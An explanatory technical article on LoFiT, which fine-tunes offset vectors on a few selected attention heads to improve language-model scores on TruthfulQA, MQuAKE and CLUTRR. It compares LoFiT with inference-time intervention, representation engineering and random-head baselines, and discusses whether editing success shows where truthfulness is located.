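# LoFiT: fine-tuning selected attention heads for truthfulness and reasoning

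## What LoFiT does and what it builds on

LoFiT (Localized Fine-Tuning on LLM Representations) adapts a large language model to a task without changing its weights. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The first stage, head selection, uses a short training run to pick a small share of the model's attention heads, 3 to 10 percent in the experiments. The second stage, offset tuning, trains one fixed vector for each selected head, which the model then adds to that head's output. Earlier methods added vectors in the same places but computed them directly from the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it reads text. Yin and colleagues wanted to know whether trained vectors do better than computed ones when both come from the same few hundred examples.

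### Where in the model the vectors go

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

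Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which work in parallel and gather information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Llama 2-7B, one of the three models in the LoFiT experiments, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads. At every token, each head produces a vector of 128 numbers called the head output, z. The layer joins its 32 head outputs end to end into one vector of 4,096 numbers, multiplies that by a matrix called the output projection, W_O, and adds the product to the residual stream.

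There is an equivalent way to do the same sum. Cut W_O into 32 blocks, one per head, multiply each head output by its own block, and add up the results. Elhage and colleagues use this to argue that heads are independent and additive. For anyone who wants to intervene, the practical upshot is that changing one head's output leaves the contributions of the other heads in that layer exactly as they were. (Later layers read the changed stream, so their heads do respond.)

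Yin and colleagues write the intervention in a general form that covers several methods:

z ← z + αv, for every head in a chosen set T

Here v is an offset vector of the same dimension as z, with a separate v for each head, and α is a single number that sets the strength of the offset. Heads outside T keep their ordinary output. A method of this type needs a way to score the heads, so that the K highest-scoring ones form T, and a way to obtain v. LoFiT has no separate α because training sets both the magnitude and the direction of each v.

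The offset is the same at every token it touches and for every prompt, so it can't carry information about the particular question. It adds a constant vector, αv times the head's block of W_O, to the residual stream, and any improvement has to come from how later layers respond to it. If such a simple change improves the answers, that is some reason to think the model already had most of what it needed to produce them. Yin and colleagues justify changing attention heads rather than another component by citing interpretability research that had tied individual heads to recognizable functions, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text or retrieving a fact from it.

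### Inference-time intervention

LoFiT is most closely related to inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They found that a simple classifier reading LLaMA-7B's activations could separate true answers from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy when it generated answers itself. The network seemed to contain information about truth that didn't reach its output, and ITI tries to bring that information out.

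1. Take questions that come with both true and false reference answers. Li and colleagues had 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Run each pair through the model and record every head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the head output alone whether the answer was true. It computes sigmoid(θ·z), where θ is a learned weight vector. Four fifths of the pairs serve for training and the rest for measuring accuracy.
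3. Rank the heads by probe accuracy and keep the best K. Many heads scored close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. The best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3 percent.
4. For each head in that set, average its outputs over the true answers and over the false answers, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference points from "false" toward "true."
5. Measure how widely the head's outputs spread along that direction (their standard deviation, σ), multiply the direction by σ and by the strength α, and add the result to the head output at every token the model generates.

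The probe picks the heads but doesn't supply the offset vector, even though its weights already define a direction that separates true from false. Li and colleagues tested that direction against the difference of means and a random direction. Their main metric multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" would otherwise get a perfect score. On this metric, unmodified LLaMA-7B scored 30.5 percent. With α tuned separately for each direction, shifting the heads along a random direction gave 31.2 percent, the probe's direction 34.8, and the difference of means 42.3. So the direction that best separates true from false is not the best one to shift along. The difference of means may not be the best either, which leaves room for LoFiT's approach of training the vector on the desired outcome.

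Selecting heads also helped. When Li and colleagues shifted only the top K heads, the score was 42.3, compared with 35.4 when they shifted all of them. They had no theory for choosing the number of heads, K, or the strength of the shift, α, and settled on K = 48 and α = 15 by trying a range of values. When the shift is too strong, the model increasingly declines to answer and the combined score falls again.

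ITI's main result, from 2023, is for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. ITI raised Alpaca's true-and-informative score on TruthfulQA from 32.5 to 65.1 percent, but its multiple-choice score rose much less, from 27.8 to 31.9. In a separate test on plain LLaMA-7B, with only 5 percent of the questions available for learning, ITI raised the true-and-informative score from 30.5 to 43.5 and barely changed multiple-choice accuracy (25.7 to 25.9). Putting worked examples in the prompt did better on both measures, reaching 49.5 and 32.5. This difference between the measures matters for the later comparison because Yin and colleagues report mostly multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA, where ITI improved least.

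ITI adds almost no computation when the model runs. Because the offsets are constant, one can multiply them by W_O in advance and store their sum as a single bias vector per layer. The same method works for LoFiT's vectors.

LoFiT builds on two broader lines of work, representation engineering and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the name representation engineering (RepE) to locating high-level concepts such as honesty in a model's internal representations and manipulating those representations to change its behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of parameters and keeps the rest frozen. LoFiT belongs to both, so Yin and colleagues test it against ITI and RepE as well as three parameter-efficient methods, LoRA, RED and ReFT. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies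 ways of steering a model through its activations partly by where the vectors come from. "Difference-based" methods subtract one set of activations from another, while "optimization-based" methods learn the change by training. In those terms, ITI is difference-based and LoFiT is optimization-based.

### TruthfulQA and its two scores

Yin and colleagues ran their main tests on three datasets and used at most 500 examples in each training set, to match how people normally use ITI and RepE.

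*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The questions span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and target "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model tends to produce because its training text makes them likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave the true but useless answer "You smash a mirror." Yin and colleagues trained LoFiT on 326 questions, tuned settings on 82 and tested on 407, with two-fold cross-validation, in which the two halves of the data take turns as the test set.

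The benchmark has two standard multiple-choice scores. For both, the evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, without listing the other candidates in the prompt. MC1 compares one true answer with several false ones and gives a point only if the true answer is the most probable. MC2 includes several true answers, rescales the probabilities of all the candidates to sum to one, and uses the total probability of the true answers as the score.

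The two can differ. Suppose two models assign the following invented, already rescaled probabilities to the answers to the mirror question, and MC1 uses the first answer as its true option.

| Candidate answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror breaks (true, used for MC1) | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| You might cut yourself (true) | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Your luck stays the same (true) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
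| You get seven years of bad luck (false) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Someone in your family dies (false) | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| **MC1** | **0** | **1** |
| **MC2** | **0.66** | **0.38** |

Model A puts two thirds of its probability on true answers and still fails MC1, because it gives the superstition more probability than the one true answer that counts. Model B narrowly passes MC1 with most of its probability on false answers. MC1 is also sensitive to small changes. Moving 0.04 of Model A's probability from the bad-luck answer to the first answer raises MC1 from 0 to 1, but MC2 only from 0.66 to 0.70. Averaging over 407 questions smooths this out a good deal, but a method that makes small improvements on many close questions can still gain far more on MC1 than on MC2.

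In 2025, TruthfulQA's creators warned in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* that a model shown all the options together can sometimes find the true one by picking the odd one out, since many of the false answers paraphrase each other. They recommended a new version with one true and one false answer per question, though they found that models scored much the same on both versions. LoFiT's evaluation scores each answer separately, so models could not use this shortcut.

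A more serious concern is that ITI and LoFiT both learn from several hundred TruthfulQA questions. Lin and colleagues intended the benchmark only for models that had seen none of its questions, and suspected that even a few examples in the prompt would make a model look more truthful than it is in real use. ITI and LoFiT can still be compared with each other because they get the same data, but a high score after training shows skill at this kind of trick question, not necessarily general honesty.

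### Two tests of reasoning

MQuAKE began as a test of knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts stored in a model. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) observed in *MQuAKE* that changing one fact should change others. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British Prime Minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Answering takes two steps, or hops, from the office to the person and then from the person to the spouse. Editing methods of the time did very badly at this. After edits with ROME, a leading method, the model GPT-J answered 7.4 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly, compared with 40.5 percent for the original questions before any edit.

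Yin and colleagues made the two-hop questions easier by putting the new fact in the prompt rather than editing it into the model. The prompt opens with "Imagine that," states the fact and then asks the question, so the model has to reason from that fact instead of relying on what its training data support. They trained on 134 examples, tuned settings on 95, and tested on 864, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

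CLUTRR, by Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019), consists of short stories about invented families, from which the model must infer a relationship that the story never states. For example, if Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, then Jim is Bob's grandfather. Yin and colleagues again kept only the two-hop problems, with 300 for training, 450 for tuning settings and 450 for testing, and again required an exact match. They added a line to the prompt telling the model to assume that the relationships in the story are true, because in early trials models sometimes responded that the names belonged to real people with different relatives.

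This version leaves out much of what made CLUTRR hard. Sinha and colleagues built CLUTRR to test whether a system trained on short chains of relationships could handle longer ones, and whether it could cope with irrelevant facts in the story. The LoFiT experiments use two-hop problems for both training and testing, split at random, so they measure how well a model learns one fairly simple kind of inference from 300 examples.

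## Choosing the attention heads, and whether the choice matters

LoFiT's first stage gives every attention head in the model a scaling vector, A, with one entry for each number in the head output. For Llama 2-7B that makes about 131,000 trainable numbers. While this stage runs, the model rescales every head output before passing it on:

z ← (1 + A) ⊙ z

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. If a head output begins (2, −1, 0.5) and its scaling vector begins (0.5, −1, 0), multiplying each output entry by one plus the matching scaling entry gives (3, 0, 0.5).

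The entries of A start as random numbers very close to zero, so at first the model behaves almost exactly as it did before. Yin and colleagues then train A on the task's examples, adding an L1 penalty to the usual training loss. The penalty is a small constant λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the entries, so an entry tends to move away from zero only if this lowers the usual loss by more than it raises the penalty. After training, they score each head by the norm (the overall size) of its scaling vector, keep the K heads with the highest scores, and discard the scaling vectors. They then start offset tuning afresh on those K heads.

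LoFiT ranks heads using scaling vectors, then trains offset vectors on the heads it selects. Yin and colleagues also tried using offsets for the selection, training them on all the heads and keeping the heads whose offsets grew largest, but this gave worse results. They hypothesize that offsets overfit more easily during the search because they edit a head's output directly, whereas scaling can only amplify or suppress what the head already produces.

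Near A = 0, the gradient for each entry of A is the matching entry of z multiplied by the loss gradient for that entry. If a head's output is close to zero, its scaling vector gets almost no training signal, even if a constant offset there might be very useful. The ranking therefore favors heads whose output already affects the task. In *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025), Lai, Fraser and Titov object to using scaling to choose which heads to shift, since a head worth rescaling may not be worth shifting.

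K, the number of heads selected, is set by hand. In the main experiments it is 16 for Gemma-7B, 32 for Llama 2-7B and 48 for Llama 2-13B, roughly 3 percent of each model's heads. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, accuracy kept rising until K reached about 10 percent of the heads and then leveled off. Because 3 percent is well below that level, I expect the choice of heads to matter most there.

### Five ways to pick the heads

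To test the ranking, Yin and colleagues changed only which heads received offset tuning. Besides LoFiT's own heads, they tried random heads, the heads that ITI's probes rank highest, the heads with the largest trained offsets, and all the heads in the layer whose probe best separated correct from incorrect responses. The TruthfulQA columns below give MC1. The MQuAKE and CLUTRR columns average the three models, and the last column averages all nine combinations of model and task.

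| Heads chosen by | TruthfulQA, Gemma-7B | TruthfulQA, Llama 2-7B | TruthfulQA, Llama 2-13B | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling vectors (LoFiT) | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |
| Probes on heads (ITI) | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Size of trained offsets | 56.7 | 52.3 | 40.1 | 71.4 | 88.6 | 69.9 |
| Random draw | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
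| Probes on whole layers | 46.7 | 52.6 | 31.5 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 67.2 |

Fine-tuning the heads LoFiT selects scores 4 points higher overall than fine-tuning random heads. The lead averages 6.4 points on TruthfulQA and 4.9 on MQuAKE, but only half a point on CLUTRR.

Training offsets on randomly chosen heads gives most of LoFiT's improvement, and selecting the heads adds the rest. Without any training, Llama 2-7B scores 28.4 on MC1. Offsets on random heads raise that to 46.6, and offsets on LoFiT's heads raise it to 58.1, so random heads give about 60 percent of the full gain. They give about 80 percent on Gemma-7B and about 90 percent on Llama 2-13B.

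LoFiT's ranking also doesn't always give the best result. On Gemma-7B, tuning a whole layer scores 71.2 on MQuAKE, compared with 69.4 for LoFiT's heads. ITI's heads score slightly higher than LoFiT's on MQuAKE with Llama 2-7B (73.8 to 73.4), and random heads score higher on CLUTRR with Llama 2-13B (90.7 to 89.7).

Some of these gaps are too small to interpret. A score near 58 percent on 817 questions has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points. LoFiT's lead over ITI's heads on TruthfulQA is 3.8 points on Gemma-7B, but only 1.0 and 0.2 on the two Llama models. Its lead over random heads is better supported. Yin and colleagues ran a paired bootstrap test, which resamples the test questions many times and compares both methods on each resample, and found a significant difference on TruthfulQA for all three models. The test accounts for chance variation in the questions but not in training or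 in the draw of random heads, and the LoFiT scores average only two random seeds.

### Swapping heads between tasks

Yin and colleagues trained offsets for each task on heads selected for a different task, to check whether the ranking simply found heads that respond well to any tuning. If it did, heads chosen for one task should work for another.

On TruthfulQA, using heads chosen for another task lowered every model's score. The largest loss was on Llama 2-7B, where MC1 fell from 58.1 to 45.8 with heads chosen for MQuAKE. (The paper's text gives the largest loss as 10 points, but these scores differ by 12.3.) Llama 2-13B scored 49.0 with heads chosen for MQuAKE and 51.2 with heads chosen for CLUTRR, both below the 54.3 it scored with random heads.

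Scores on MQuAKE fell less, by 0.5 to 4.8 points, and on Gemma-7B and Llama 2-13B the heads chosen for other tasks still did better than random ones. Some heads may therefore be useful for more than one task. On CLUTRR, only one of the six swaps caused a significant drop, from 89.7 to 85.1 when Llama 2-7B used heads chosen for TruthfulQA. Yin and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR is easy enough to learn without specially chosen heads, which is consistent with how well random heads did on it.

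Training on TruthfulQA used direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a true answer relative to a false one. For the other two tasks, the model learned to produce the correct answer. Heads selected on TruthfulQA may therefore suit the training objective as much as the subject matter. The swap experiment can't separate the two, which complicates reading these results as evidence about truthfulness.

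When Yin and colleagues repeated the head selection for the same task with another random seed, 88 to 97 percent of the heads were the same. Different tasks shared far fewer heads, 12 to 19 percent on Llama 2-7B and 25 to 35 percent on Llama 2-13B, though chance would give only about 3 percent. Each task's heads also tended to cluster in neighboring layers, and in the Llama models the clusters for different tasks were at different depths.

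Gemma-7B is an exception to the paper's summary that every pair of tasks shares "less than a third" of its selected heads. In this model, the TruthfulQA and CLUTRR sets share 10 of 16 heads (62 percent). Yet tuning the CLUTRR heads gave a score of 55.2 on TruthfulQA, the same as tuning random heads and 5.3 points below tuning the heads selected for TruthfulQA. Either the six heads that differ account for most of the benefit, or chance plays a considerable part in differences of this size.

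### When random heads work just as well

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a conclusion that seems to conflict with LoFiT's. They used the ITI setup (TruthfulQA, the Alpaca-7B model, and the 16 heads with the most accurate probes) to test whether a successful edit at some location shows that the model encodes truthfulness there.

The first experiment used ITI's computed vectors. Generated answers had clearly higher true-and-informative scores with the probe-chosen heads than with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Many of the random sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. On this evidence, the probes seemed to have found heads with a special role in truthfulness.

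But a computed vector may be a poor edit, and it may be especially poor at heads where the probe finds little signal. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could for each set of heads, using an objective that favors true answers over false ones. Their edit adds this to the residual stream at each layer:

⟨a, o⟩ · W_O b

Here o contains all the head outputs in the layer, and b holds a trained vector for each chosen head and zeros for the others. The product ⟨a, o⟩ is a single number that sets the strength of the edit. Unlike LoFiT's constant offset, this edit varies in size and sign with o.

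With trained edits, the difference in generated answers largely disappeared. Random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the probe-chosen set, and both came close to training across all the heads. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the all-heads result on their own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy.

The single-head result helps explain the result for sets of 16. If about 5 in 24 heads can match the full result alone, a random set of 16 will contain about three such heads on average and will miss them all only about 2 percent of the time. The other 19 of the 24 heads did not match the full result, so location still mattered when editing a single head, but probe accuracy did not predict which heads would work.

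Both sets of findings can be true because the experiments differ in several ways, most importantly in what they measure. LoFiT's comparison of head sets uses MC1, which depends on the probabilities of fixed answers, while Wang and Veitch's main result concerns answers the model writes itself. A model can come to give a listed true answer a higher probability than a listed false one and still write something else, if both remain improbable. On multiple-choice scores, Wang and Veitch did find a small advantage for the probe-chosen heads, in the same direction as the advantage in LoFiT's experiments.

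Their edits were also more flexible, and they trained on about 490 questions, compared with LoFiT's 326. A more powerful edit with more data can probably make up for a worse location. They also tested only heads chosen by probes, not by scaling vectors. Yin and colleagues did evaluate generated answers, but only with LoFiT's own heads. Neither paper compared generated answers after offset tuning on LoFiT's heads and on random ones, which would show whether the choice of heads matters.

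### Useful heads and the location of truthfulness

LoFiT's results support the claim that these heads are useful to tune, at least for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores with a small number of heads and constant offsets. The claim that the model stores truthfulness in these heads is much stronger. It would require evidence that the heads are necessary, for instance that disabling them makes the model lose its ability to tell true answers from false ones. Neither the comparison of selection methods nor the task swap tests this.

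To improve a benchmark score, someone only needs heads that respond well to training, but to monitor a model's honesty by watching a few heads, they need to know that the model can't become dishonest through other heads. Wang and Veitch argue that their results rule out such monitoring, because changes in unrelated places can alter the behavior just as well.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already found that causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores a fact, gave no insight into which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing that fact with a new one. They could change a stored fact by editing weights somewhere other than where existing methods located it.

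### Later methods for choosing heads

Scaling vectors may be an imperfect way to find useful heads, so a better ranking might improve LoFiT. Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried a more elaborate ranking in *REAL* because they were concerned that a head may carry information about truthfulness in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

For each head, they train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses the head's output and then reconstructs it. The compressed version has eight segments, and the network replaces each with the closest of 32 learned vectors, called codes. An added training term pulls the codes of true answers together and pushes them away from those of false answers. Two more small networks then learn which sequences of codes are typical of true and of false answers. The head's score is the probability that this system rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly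 chosen false one.

Using the 32 top-ranked heads in place of LoFiT's own raised MC1 on all three models tested:

| Model | MC1, LoFiT's heads | MC1, REAL's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 58.14 | 59.61 |
| Llama-7B | 54.52 | 55.93 |
| Llama 2-7B-Chat | 59.56 | 60.90 |

MC2 also rose, by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Each MC1 gain is smaller than the standard error of roughly 1.7 points, though chance is a less likely explanation because all three models improved. Zhan and colleagues also report better generated answers on Llama 2-7B-Chat, which suggests that head selection can affect more than multiple-choice scores. The method takes about 50 seconds of training per head. Training all the heads of a 7B Llama model one after another would take about 14 hours, but they can be trained in parallel.

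The same ranking helped ITI far more, raising its MC1 on Llama 2-7B from 32.9 to 39.3, a gain of 6.4 points compared with 1.5 for LoFiT. Wang and Veitch also found that the choice of heads made a large difference with computed vectors but a small one with trained edits. Training can apparently compensate for a mediocre choice of heads in a way that subtracting two averages can't. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, REAL's top heads overlapped very little with the probe-chosen ones, which is further reason to doubt that either method has found a unique set of heads responsible for truthfulness.

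*LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why probes are a poor way to choose heads. A probe measures how well a head's output reveals a property, which many heads' outputs can do, but few heads have much influence on whether the model expresses that property. *LocUS* instead ranks heads by how closely their contribution to the residual stream matches the directions that make the model produce relevant words, such as insults for toxicity. With computed vectors, the full method beat ITI in eight of nine model-task combinations, and head selection accounted for most of its gain over steering whole layers. The tasks were toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy, and the method needs a property that shows up in word choice, so it may not work for truthfulness. Still, the explanation suggests why scaling vectors could be a better guide than probes, because rescaling a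 head changes the loss only if the head's output influences the answer.

Experiments on other tasks, reported in 2026, disagree about how much the choice of heads matters. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) describes Soteria, a safety method that targets heads linked to harmful output. For a Llama model on one benchmark's high-resource languages, using random heads reduced harmful output from 0.42 to 0.32, and using the targeted heads reduced it much further. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) chose heads by how well their activations separate correct from incorrect reasoning, and reports no consistent advantage over random heads. However, steering had no reliable benefit in those experiments, so there was little for a better choice of heads to improve.

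*Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the closest parallel to LoFiT's first stage. It also ranks heads by a training signal, in this case the size of their gradients before fine-tuning begins. It then trains the weights of half the heads by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and instruction following. Training the top half worked better than training the bottom half in every comparison on two Qwen3 models and a Mistral model. Training the top half usually worked better than training a random half too, but on the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the random half sometimes did better.

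## Learning the offset vectors, and the gains over inference-time intervention

After head selection, LoFiT gives each chosen head a new offset vector v and trains only those vectors. For 32 heads in Llama 2-7B, the vectors have 4,096 parameters in total. Like the scaling vectors, the offset vectors start close to zero. Yin and colleagues train them on the same examples they used to choose the heads.

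On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, training minimizes cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. For each token of the correct answer, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token given all the tokens before it. Yin and colleagues made five passes through the data in batches of eight examples, on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory. They tuned the learning rate for each model and task, choosing values from 0.005 to 0.02.

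### Training on true and false answers

For TruthfulQA they used DPO instead, because ordinary fine-tuning had barely improved truthfulness in the ITI experiments. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned all of LLaMA-7B's weights on 5 percent of the questions, the true-and-informative score rose from 30.5 to 36.1 percent, but multiple-choice accuracy fell from 25.7 to 24.2 percent.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from pairs of answers to the same question. For a true answer t and a false answer f, the loss is:

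−log sigmoid( β · [ log(p_v(t) / p_0(t)) − log(p_v(f) / p_0(f)) ] )

Here p_v is the probability the model gives an answer with the offsets in place, and p_0 is the probability it gave before training. The constant β, which Yin and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in these probabilities. At the start both ratios are about 1, so the bracketed term is about 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the true answer and halves that of the false one, the bracketed term becomes log 4, or 1.39, and the loss drops to 0.41.

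The loss depends only on how probable the true answer is relative to the false one, so it also falls when both become less probable, as long as the false one's probability shrinks by a larger factor. MC1 depends on much the same comparison. ITI computes its vectors from average activations, without using these probabilities, so some of LoFiT's lead on MC1 may come from training on an objective very similar to the test.

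### A constant added to each layer

Because LoFiT's offsets are constant, one can store them as a bias in each layer, as with ITI. If W_i is the block of the output projection that belongs to head i, that bias is:

Σ v_i W_i

The sum runs over the layer's selected heads. ITI's edit has the same form but uses computed vectors instead of trained ones. Li and colleagues released a version of Llama 2-7B-Chat with ITI built into it this way.

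Given the same heads, LoFiT could learn the vectors that ITI uses. Both methods can make the same kinds of change, so any difference in their scores must come from which heads they use and how they obtain the vectors.

The choice of heads limits which constants a layer can add. In Llama 2-7B, one head's block turns 128 numbers into a vector of 4,096, so offsets on that head can span at most 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions. Any head still leaves training a good deal of freedom, which may partly explain why random heads work as well as they do.

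### The gains, and where they come from

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT with ITI, using about 3 percent of the heads for each, and with RepE, which adds computed vectors to one whole layer. For TruthfulQA, they adapted ITI's evaluation code.

| Model | Method | MC1 | MC2 | MQuAKE | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | No intervention | 31.5 | 48.1 | 23.3 | 60.2 |
| | ITI | 29.7 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 67.3 |
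| | RepE | 38.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 66.9 |
| | LoFiT | 60.5 | 79.4 | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-7B | No intervention | 28.4 | 43.4 | 18.9 | 64.7 |
| | ITI | 33.4 | 49.5 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
| | RepE | 46.8 | 64.4 | 37.9 | 66.2 |
| | LoFiT | 58.1 | 75.8 | 73.4 | 89.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | No intervention | 29.1 | 44.3 | 25.4 | 64.7 |
| | ITI | 32.7 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 72.7 |
| | RepE | 43.7 | 66.4 | 40.6 | 64.1 |
| | LoFiT | 56.7 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 89.7 |

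LoFiT beat both ITI and RepE on every measure with every model, by at least 9.6 points. RepE did better than ITI on TruthfulQA, and ITI slightly lowered Gemma-7B's MC1 score. A better intervention strength for ITI would probably not close the gap with LoFiT. Zhan and colleagues tried seven strengths on Llama 2-7B-Chat, and ITI's MC1 score peaked at 35.2, compared with 59.6 for LoFiT on the same model.

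Together, these scores and the head-selection experiments show how much of the TruthfulQA gain comes from training the vectors and how much comes from choosing different heads. All scores below are MC1.

| Vectors | Heads | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 31.5 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Computed | ITI's | 29.7 | 33.4 | 32.7 |
| Trained | Random | 55.2 | 46.6 | 54.3 |
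| Trained | ITI's | 56.7 | 57.1 | 56.5 |
| Trained | LoFiT's | 60.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |

On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT leads ITI by 24.7 points. Training new vectors for ITI's own heads accounts for 23.7 of them, and switching to LoFiT's heads adds the last point. Training accounts for 27.0 of 30.8 points on Gemma-7B and 23.8 of 24.0 on Llama 2-13B. Even on random heads, trained vectors beat ITI by 13 points or more. Almost all of LoFiT's advantage over ITI on this measure therefore comes from learning the vectors. (The split might look different in the other order, but Yin and colleagues did not try computed vectors on LoFiT's heads.)

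Trained vectors also outperformed ITI on MQuAKE, where training used cross-entropy instead of DPO. Llama 2-7B scored 34.5 with ITI and 73.8 with trained vectors on the same heads.

### Answers the models write themselves

To see whether the gain extends beyond multiple choice, Yin and colleagues had the tuned models answer the TruthfulQA test questions freely and used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. They also tested LoRA and RED. The last column for each model is the product of the percentages of true and informative answers.

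| Method | 7B: true | 7B: informative | 7B: product | 13B: true | 13B: informative | 13B: product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35.7 | 92.7 | 33.1 | 38.6 | 93.9 | 36.3 |
| ITI | 52.3 | 81.4 | 42.6 | 46.9 | 78.5 | 36.8 |
| LoRA | 64.3 | 88.0 | 56.6 | 67.2 | 90.5 | 60.8 |
| RED | 66.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 | 67.0 | 94.6 | 63.4 |
| LoFiT | 67.2 | 87.5 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 90.7 | 61.2 |

LoFiT also outperformed ITI on free-form answers. The product of its rates of true and informative answers was 16 points higher than ITI's on Llama 2-7B and 24 points higher on Llama 2-13B, where ITI hardly improved on the original model. LoFiT gave true answers most often, by a very small margin, but RED had the highest product on both models because its answers were more often informative.

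The informativeness scores depend heavily on the judge. Yin and colleagues told GPT-4 to judge only whether an answer was relevant and informative, regardless of whether it was correct. Their prompt included sample scores from 0 to 1, and an answer needed 0.5 to pass. In those samples, the two-word answer "The seeds" got 0.9, and the false statement that watermelon seeds are poisonous got 0.7.

Zhan and colleagues used a stricter test, in which gpt-5-mini judged answers from Llama 2-7B-Chat. An answer had to contain concrete detail to count as informative, so a correct but bare "No, that's false" did not count. They also tested both kinds of vector on the heads chosen by REAL, their own selection method.

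| Method | True | Informative | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 33.3 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| ITI | 54.6 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| LoFiT | 67.7 | 18.7 | 12.7 |
| Computed vectors, REAL's heads | 77.6 | 27.6 | 21.4 |
| Trained vectors, REAL's heads | 75.2 | 28.5 | 21.4 |

LoFiT's truth score is close to the one GPT-4 gave for the base model, but its informativeness is 18.7 percent instead of 87.5 percent. The stricter rubric probably explains most of this gap, since the unmodified chat model scored only 5.3 percent. LoFiT still improved both truth and informativeness.

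The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the multiple-choice results. On REAL's heads, computed vectors did as well as trained ones, and both did better than LoFiT with its own heads. On MC1, computed vectors on REAL's heads scored 37.0 and trained ones scored 60.9. REAL also adjusts the strength of the computed vectors head by head, so this is not plain ITI with different heads. Still, training's large advantage on multiple-choice questions disappeared when the model wrote its own answers. This result comes from one model and one judge, but it's the best reason to doubt that the split of the MC1 gain applies to truthfulness in general.

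### Beyond TruthfulQA

To check whether tuning on TruthfulQA made the model worse at other tasks, Yin and colleagues tested Llama 2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA (trivia questions), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects). For the first two, they used test sets from Li and colleagues, who had paired each correct answer with a false but plausible one written by GPT-4.

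| Method | TruthfulQA MC1 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 33.7 | 76.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| ITI | 40.0 | 72.7 | 60.6 | 37.3 |
| RED | 54.0 | 74.9 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| LoRA | 51.3 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| LoFiT | 54.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 | 40.5 |

LoFiT was the only method that didn't lower any of the three outside scores. ITI lowered all three, although it had raised them by 1.5 to 4.7 points in the original ITI experiments on LLaMA-7B. These side effects evidently vary by model.

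These results show that the model kept its knowledge, but not that it became more truthful on new kinds of questions. LoFiT gained 20.8 points on TruthfulQA and 0.2 to 1.5 points on the other tests, which mostly measure whether a model knows a fact rather than whether it resists a popular misconception. A better test would use misconception questions from a different source, with answers in a different style.

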